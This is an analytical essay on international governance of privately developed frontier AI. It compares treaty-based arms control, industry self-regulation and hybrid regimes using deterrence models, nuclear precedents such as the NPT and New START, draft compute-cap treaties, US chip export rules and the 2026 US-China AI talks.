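# International cooperation on AI built by private companies: arms control, industry-led and hybrid models

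## Who controls frontier AI, and what cooperation must achieve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies train them, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States and a handful of rivals in China. Some of the dangers researchers associate with these models, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction or a loss of human control over the models, would cross borders. Governments traditionally address such dangers through treaties, but treaties bind states, and the people who would have to act differently mostly work for companies.

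Older weapons and industries provide some precedents for dealing with this mismatch. Governments have limited one another's arsenals through arms control. Companies in some dangerous trades have written their own safety rules and inspected one another. In other cases, governments and companies have shared the work within a single regime (a standing set of rules, bodies and procedures that governs one problem across borders). Which of these arrangements could suit frontier AI depends first on who controls which parts of it.

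### What companies decide and what states hold

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) questions Maas's frequent references to what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman doubts that any such group exists. On his account, a small number of private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments also hold real power, but of a different kind, and nothing obliges firms and governments to pursue the same goals.

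Law is the obvious way for a government to control AI, but it is slow. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and adopted it three years later, after legislators had hurriedly added provisions on generative AI. Controls on chips work faster. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations that run on them, and the US government restricts exports of the best chips. Those restrictions raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A government can also decide who may sell in its market and attach terms to what it buys, though suppliers can seek terms of their own. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic clashed publicly after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the department not to use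 its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

How strictly a government uses these levers changes from year to year. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of certain closed models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. It kept controls on advanced chips but let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). By October 2026 it had also provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Chesterman puts "regulation" in quotation marks when describing this scrutiny because participation was voluntary and the benchmarking was classified. The vice president had praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super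 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In December six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Some of what looks like private power results from one government's choice, and a later government could choose differently. But it could not command companies on another state's territory, where it would have only indirect influence, mainly through control over access to chips.

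Most states have little power of either sort. In 2024 the United Nations found that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none. When UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact that year, they committed to bringing their own digital legislation into line with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect the same principles.

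### Three models and five jobs

In a state-centred model, governments make the rules, check each other's compliance and are responsible for breaches on their territory, including those by companies. In an industry-led model, companies write the rules and check one another, with little or no government involvement, and a company that cheats can usually lose no more than its membership, its reputation or some customers. In a hybrid model, governments and companies divide the work of setting, checking and enforcing rules. For example, an industry body might draft the technical standard, while public inspectors check that firms meet it and customs officers turn away the products of those that fail. The December auditing commitments are hard to classify because the White House announced them but the companies hire the auditors.

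Whatever the model, somebody has to do five jobs.

1. Set a rule. "Develop responsibly" will not do, because nobody can tell when a company has broken it.
2. Check it. Verification is the means by which others establish that a party is keeping an agreement.
3. Punish breaches. Detection alone does not do this, and the two are separate enough that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers detection at length and leaves enforcement out of scope.
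4. Keep members in. A member that can leave at no cost can escape any punishment, and inspection may itself drive members away if it costs them more than the agreement is worth.
5. Revise the rule. Chips improve and accumulate even while everyone complies, so a limit that was safe in the first year may be useless in the third.

### Two races at once

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to rivals that don't. This is the standing objection to pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier models' improvement that several heads of AI companies endorsed in September 2026. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when the objection holds. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pause) and 1 (flat out), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g somewhere in between. As long as the more advanced firm stays level with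 safety research or below it, nothing can go wrong. Above that line a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the effective hazard, roughly the average rate of disaster that two firms run if they race on past the safety line. Then:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not;
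- if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

The middle band runs from 0.5 to 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. Fudenberg and Koh take a case at 0.9, where both firms would do better if both paced. But a leader that paces while its rival races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. That small difference is enough to keep the leader racing.

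More companies make the problem worse. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Players face a similar problem in each round of the laboratory game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), because unsafe development earns more whatever the others do, and the harm comes later, as accumulated risk.

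Governments are in much the same position with one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the problem that they may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations: both states pause, both race, both would pause if each could trust the other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The result depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, confidence that superintelligence is possible, and above all how bad the two governments believe a loss of control would be. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause looks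 limited at present but is growing. Their claim that it is growing deserves some caution, since two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The claim also rests largely on open letters and opinion polls, while the model depends on what governments believe.

The United States and China may not be racing at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that much of the talk of a race comes from technology companies with an interest in it, and that China may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed.

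Each race intensifies the other. Companies cite foreign rivals as a reason against restraint at home. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same argument when the Future of Life Institute issued its call, pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba and its $53 billion roadmap towards superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives this worry some support. It finds that some domestic pacing rules lower the leading country's own probability of catastrophe but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the race and let an unrestrained follower catch up at a dangerous stage. The calibration is illustrative, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures.

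A small example with invented numbers shows the levels together. Companies A and B share a home country, and C is based abroad. They compete for a market worth 120, and each company's share is proportional to its speed, which can be 1 (paced) or 2 (racing). Every company that races adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident in which each of the three companies would lose 200, so each racer imposes an expected loss of 10 on every company, including itself.

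| Who races | A earns | B earns | C earns | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| C only | 20 | 20 | 50 | 5% |
| A and C | 28 | 4 | 28 | 10% |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15% |

Suppose A and B make a pact to pace and C ignores it. The pact is still worth having because it cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%, and A and B each earn 20 instead of the 10 they would earn in a free-for-all. But half the value of a complete agreement is lost, and C earns 50, which is more than it would earn as a member. A and B cannot change that through the terms of their pact, but governments could. Suppose A's and B's home country and its allies adopted a market-access condition, which would allow only companies that meet the standard to sell there. If this cost C 15, C would earn 35 by staying out and 40 by joining. However, C's government might value a national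 lead in AI and subsidise the racing, which would put A's and B's government under pressure to release them from the pact.

### When cheating pays

The pact between A and B has an internal weakness as well. Each could earn 28 by secretly racing. A party has reason to keep an agreement only if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that others catch it cheating, L is what it loses if they do, and G is what it gains by cheating unnoticed. This is the deterrence condition. It follows from comparing two payoffs: what compliance brings for certain, and the gamble of a large payoff if nobody notices and a poor one if somebody does.

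For company A, the gain from cheating, G, is 28 − 20 = 8. If B finds out, B starts racing too and A ends up with 10 instead of 28, so the loss, L, is 18. B's threat to race is believable because pacing alone would leave B with 4. The pact holds if the chance of detection, p, exceeds 8/18, or about 44%. At 30%, A's expected loss is 5.4, which is less than the gain of 8, so A is better off cheating. At 60%, the expected loss is 10.8 and the pact becomes stable. A fine of 10, added to the loss from the pact's breakdown, would also be just enough at 30% detection, because the expected loss would be 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

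C's absence makes the pact more fragile as well as less valuable, because outsiders reduce the benefits that a member would risk losing by cheating. If C were a member, a cheat would gain 10 and stand to lose 40, so a detection rate above 25% would be enough to deter cheating.

Gan solves a more careful version for two states considering a pause. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each state, a secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0, so G is 0.7 and L is 2.2. To be deterred from cheating, each state must expect at least about a 32% chance of discovery. That is a modest requirement, but a state that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would go undetected about 68% of the time.

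Discovery also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, and a 32% chance of discovery within that time requires monitoring that produces a finding every 31 months on average. But compute keeps growing during the pause. By month 24, a secret programme would catch up in 5.74 months, so monitoring has to be about twice as intense to give the same chance of timely discovery. Past a certain point, the cost of monitoring cancels out everything the two sides gain by cooperating, and they refuse to pay. With these payoffs, they reach that point at month 18.9, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. A regime that deters cheating can therefore still fail at the fourth job on the list, keeping its members.

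For companies, the weak term is p, because a laboratory can build a model and use it internally long before anyone outside knows it exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats for a time T before its rival notices gains a lasting lead of T × (1 − g). If g = ½, half a year of secrecy gives it a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. In part of the middle band, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival notices stays below a certain length. They suggest shortening this delay with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to the company.

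The condition covers only secret cheating. A state might instead break an agreement openly and all at once, counting on speed, even though inspectors would see the breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives this as a reason why agreements that rely on verification alone could be unstable.

### What a historical case can show

None of these models has much data behind it. Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. Evidence about how real inspectors, companies and governments behave has to come from regimes that have existed, such as nuclear treaties and chemical industry codes, and it is unclear how much of that evidence applies to AI.

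A past case can prove that something is possible, such as rivals letting inspectors into a sensitive plant, and it can show which of the five jobs a regime failed at. It can't supply a probability, because nobody can rerun history without the treaty. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the nuclear non-proliferation regime adopted the instruments that states would agree to, which were not the most foolproof ones. A weak rule in an old treaty may therefore mean only that states would not agree to a stronger one, not that a stronger one would have failed.

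The nuclear comparison is the most studied. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that explicitly use nuclear history or strategy to discuss AI governance, found through scholarly databases, a preprint server, web searches and reference lists. One group studies the earliest years of nuclear technology, when scientists foresaw the bomb and tried to control it. A second covers international security and strategy, and tends to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a warhead, is a general-purpose technology. A third proposes international institutions and agreements, often an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most qualify that proposal heavily. The newest group examines domestic safety regulation and borrows operator liability, incident reporting and a duty to demonstrate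 safety in advance from nuclear power.

Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear technology point to important differences. AI is largely software, it develops faster, and it is harder to monitor. Private industry leads its development, whereas governments led early nuclear work, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe how the two situations differ. Those differences can in turn reveal that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The analogy can also widen the range of proposals that people take seriously, since statesmen once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

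This is partly persuasive. But Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which probably removed some of the analogy's sharper critics. Counting what scholars use a comparison for also cannot show that it leads them to the right answer. The third use is the weakest as evidence, because we learn little about whether a proposal would have worked from the fact that serious people once made it.

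*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, is more useful for choosing among models because it states conditions under which particular models could suit AI. Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear-style international governance could suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most of the work to private standard-setters, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer offers genetic engineering as a model, because trusted scientific bodies in that field turned researchers' own norms into guidelines.

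He treats encryption as a warning, since the US government tried and failed to control the export of something that was mostly mathematics and software. Genetic engineering provides both a success and a failure. In the 1970s, researchers paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and resumed under agreed restrictions. The community was small and the questions were narrow and technical. Decades later, a larger field with more money and deeper ethical disputes could not agree on a position on editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies.

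Frontier AI fits partly into two of Vermeer's categories. Training a leading model resembles the nuclear case because it takes vast numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But the finished model is a file, and once someone steals or publishes it, the problem becomes more like controlling encryption. Fissile material can't be copied and spread in this way.

These conditions and the terms of p × L > G give five features for judging how closely any past regime resembles frontier AI.

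| Feature | What it affects | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | How many must join, and how strong the pull to race is | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Visibility of the activity | The chance of catching a cheat, p | Chips and data centres fairly visible; internal models and copied weights not |
| Agreement about the risk | Whether anyone wants a rule, and whether members will punish a breach | Partial, and disputed within governments and the industry |
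| Cost of restraint | The gain from cheating, G | High for a company acting alone, lower if all slow together |
| Private or state ownership | Who must consent, who can open the doors to inspectors, and who pays for a breach | Private, with states holding chips, law and markets |

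## Arms control between states

Governments have worked harder to restrain nuclear weapons by treaty than to restrain any other technology. Most states have promised never to acquire them and let inspectors check that they keep the promise. The United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's warheads, also spent decades capping their own arsenals. Both arrangements rely on commitments made by states.

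### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help anyone else acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange gained access to civilian nuclear technology and the same promise from its neighbours. About 190 states have joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

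The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the promise. Each non-nuclear member first declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. The plants then keep accounts, much as a warehouse does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and holds 103 kg at the closing count, 2 kg are missing. Somebody may have taken the plutonium, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, so a 2 kg shortfall needs explaining but does not prove that there is a weapons programme. Accounts are less informative at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts cannot rule out a loss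 of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

Inspectors therefore don't rely on the books alone. They count fuel, take samples, and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing, the target is a year. Gan's model of a pause in AI also requires the other side to discover a violation while it can still respond.

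These safeguards cover only what a state has declared. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme whose extent became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up the voluntary Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs for traces of nuclear material.

When the inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the case goes to the IAEA's 35-country board, which can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The council can order sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. These are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. The process can take years. An opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the board referred Iran to the council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December.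 In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, a form of enforcement that the treaty doesn't provide for.

Suppliers' export rules also give a country that wants reactors a commercial reason to keep admitting inspectors. NPT members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only if the IAEA can safeguard them. In 1974 India tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally sold sensitive goods only to states that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, though they made an exception for India in 2008.

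A member can also leave the treaty by giving three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before the period ended, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many signatories do not recognise the withdrawal (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but their objection did not stop the programme. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of detection was close to 1, but no loss that other states were willing to impose outweighed the value North Korea's government put on having a bomb.

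### Limits between nuclear rivals

The NPT did not limit the arsenals of the five nuclear powers. Washington and Moscow negotiated their own limits, most recently in New START, which came into force in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

The counting rules gave up some accuracy to make checking easier. Each missile counted as the number of warheads actually mounted on it. Each bomber counted as one warhead because bombers normally stand unloaded, with nothing on them to count, although a B-52 can carry as many as 20 cruise missiles. A force of 60 bombers and 300 missiles with four warheads each therefore counted as 1,260 warheads, even if the bombers could have carried several hundred more.

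Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces twice a year. Each could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to protect the design. Both sides monitored the rest by satellite, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites. No outside body judged compliance, but a government that cheated risked losing the treaty and its limits on the other side.

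Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. It said it would still respect the numerical limits, but the United States had no inspectors on Russian bases to confirm this. The treaty expired in February 2026, nearly six years after inspections stopped.

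### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

A far more ambitious scheme had failed at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the controls were working.

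The Soviet Union objected to that order because it would have had to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb project before the United States gave up its arsenal. It proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, with controls to follow, which would have required the United States to disarm on trust. It also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where most members sided with the United States. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan made no progress in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme before Baruch presented the plan, so better drafting probably would not have saved it.

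By 1968 governments were considering the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which was more limited than earlier proposals and which they wanted more. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. The NPT did not require either superpower to disarm first or to open its military sites. Each had begun to see by satellite what the other was building, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed inspectors. Many of the countries that renounced nuclear weapons had little prospect of building them.

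Finke argues that states accepted unprecedented inspections because they strongly believed in the danger, and cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had carried at least a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

The Baruch dispute has a parallel in AI. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a freeze would preserve an American lead, and Beijing could object much as Moscow did. However, the positions are less lopsided than in 1946, because both countries already have advanced models and the same limit could apply to both from the same day.

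### A draft treaty for AI

The case for a treaty starts with powers that only governments have. A government can compel every company on its territory to obey a limit, including those that would never join a voluntary pact, and it can offer its own restraint in exchange for a rival government's. Inspectors could also count chips more easily than judge whether a model is dangerous.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, wrote a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, the model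 OpenAI released in 2023. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach the upper limit, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could not easily reach it in secret. The draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

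Critics object that AI has too many uses to be governed like nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear energy supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. It recommends working through bodies that already set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The draft treaty partly meets the objection, since companies could keep selling existing models and the ban would fall on large new training runs. But those runs also produce the next commercial products. Giving them up would be a far greater sacrifice than renouncing the bomb was for most NPT members, so the gain from cheating, G, would be larger too. Sector regulators could control how a hospital or an airline uses a model,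 but they would have no authority over a dangerous model inside its developer's own buildings.

AI Frontiers also argues that simply having a nuclear bomb gives a state strategic value, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That makes it harder to decide where to set a limit, but it may also make the limit easier to defend. A state that secretly trained a slightly larger model would gain a slight advantage, whereas one hidden bomb can change a region's balance of power. This argument weakens if a small lead in AI can quickly grow into a large one, as many supporters of a treaty fear.

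A cap on compute also does not limit progress in algorithms. Finke concedes that it would not pause AI, because better methods and data would keep improving models below the limit. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after five years a training run at the cap would match one that needed 32 times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues' ban on research is meant to close this gap, but a few people with notebooks and modest computers can do such research, and inspectors would have trouble finding them. Nuclear inspectors faced a milder version of this problem, because even a hidden enrichment plant is a physical site. A cap could therefore delay more capable AI, provided member states lowered it as methods improved.

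Private ownership is another difficulty. Governments owned the missiles that New START counted, so no company had to consent to an inspection. Governments that signed an AI treaty would have to pass laws binding Anthropic, Alibaba and other developers. States do this routinely, and commercial nuclear plants have admitted IAEA inspectors for decades. But the deterrence condition would have to hold for both the state and the company. A government might stand to lose a great deal if its rival resumed racing, while a company under its jurisdiction would face only the penalties in domestic law. A government that would quietly welcome a breakthrough might also not inspect its own companies thoroughly, so international inspectors would need their own access.

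*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), written by the organisers of a new initiative, calls on governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology jointly before decisions made now limit later ones. Companies would then help set the rules, which would make the regime a hybrid even if states alone enforced them. This would bring in the people who know most about the systems, but they have a commercial interest in where the limits are set.

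### How a limit on AI would end

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, examines the neglected question of how long any limit governments chose would last. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute like Scher and colleagues', and that some countries outside the agreement have a weaker ability to build frontier AI. It also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Signatories would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, since a breach would bring few material penalties.

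Finke looked at how earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer can end. None of them specifies how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could be ended for everyone. Their clauses deal mostly with a member that wants to leave early. An AI treaty also needs conditions for ending the whole agreement, because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

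Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards. In order of importance, they are whether the condition tracks the real danger, whether it leaves states enough sovereignty, whether others can verify it, and whether it has worked before. Sovereignty ranks high because a state will probably break a treaty it finds intolerable if it faces little punishment. The table gives Finke's ratings of four of the conditions on two of the standards, with each condition's main weakness.

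| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race on that date |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Calm under a cap proves little about safety without one, and opponents of relaxation could stage incidents |
| States create a single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs rare cooperation, and an essential member could hold it up |
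| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |

The last condition comes closest to what matters, but nobody can yet define it well, so Finke proposes to postpone the definition. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising it, covering AI systems out of human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or terminate it. Finke modelled the plan on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer before agreeing how to protect it. Unlike that convention, Finke's treaty would impose a cap from the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

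This design is weak in year five, when a government that wants to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free of the cap without breaking the agreement. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase might require only a chosen subset of members to agree, which would stop one state from blocking a relaxation. Extensions need the same protection. If the cap continued until a qualified majority voted to end it, a single government could not end it by refusing to agree, though some governments would then be less willing to sign.

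A member could withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is a year, so the members would be free to respond before the outsider caught up. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study, 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

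The same clause would help a member that had planned to leave all along. The cap restricts training runs, not the number of chips a country owns, so a government could lawfully fill data centres for years, give notice, and start a very large run four months later. Its rivals could also prepare during those four months, but they might not have comparable data centres. A limit on total stocks of chips, or a duty to declare them, would reduce that advantage.

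Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited the size and guns of warships, and no signatory could terminate it before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, about as early as the terms permitted. Having no early exit may have kept the signatories in for 14 years, but it did not keep Japan in once its government had decided to build a larger navy.

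The paper's most uncertain assumption is that governments willing to negotiate would regard AI much as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke supports this with a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, whose signatories include leading AI figures from the United States and China. But the scientists and executives who signed it spoke for themselves, not for their governments. AI Frontiers stresses that the nuclear regime rested on a consensus about the bomb's destructiveness, and that no such consensus exists for AI.

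States need not agree completely about the danger, though. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little during the Cold War, but they still limited their missiles because each preferred a predictable rival. A shared wish for predictability might be enough for states to declare large data centres or give advance notice of large training runs, but probably not for them to accept a ban as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

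### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, because Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But AI Frontiers argues that the comparison fails. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and more efficient algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware.

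These problems are real, but the comparison makes nuclear controls look tighter than they were. Many countries mine uranium, though enriching it is harder. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supplier controls slowed the spread of the bomb and made it more expensive, but did not stop it. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls can give the country imposing them a window of time. A treaty could use that window, particularly if it included the countries most likely to build a rival supply.

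A larger difference is that a state can normally buy a reactor under the nuclear rules if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, whereas American chip controls make China no such offer. The controls are meant to keep a rival behind, and a Chinese company cannot get better chips by opening its data centres to inspectors. *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026) reported that Xi Jinping wants the restrictions loosened, so a trade of chips for inspections is at least conceivable. This would be risky for Washington, because China could keep the chips after sending the inspectors home, and North Korea's exit from the NPT is not an encouraging precedent.

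In November 2026, by contrast, the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese customers had been able to get around the limits on shipments by renting advanced chips in countries where the chips were legal, and a new rule would stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the details.

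An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. Linked data centres count together, and centres that already exceed this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. There is an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule formally rescinds most of the Biden administration's January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

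These rules show that states can already impose duties on private AI suppliers in other countries without a treaty. They also show the limits of acting alone. China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence after the November rule, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few as they tried to build up their own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China's own chips improve, export controls will give Washington less bargaining power.

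### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but to little that resembles arms control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had already discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese release lists the same two items and sets the next round of the dialogue for November (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level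 contacts.

A channel for discussing incidents is useful even between governments that barely trust each other. If an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could explain, before the victim retaliated, that nobody had ordered the attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons nine years later. The hotline didn't cause those agreements, but it shows that a modest arrangement, with no weapons limits for either side to violate, can come first.

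Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. That phrase should carry little weight until either government publishes what it covers. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend that principle to conventional force.

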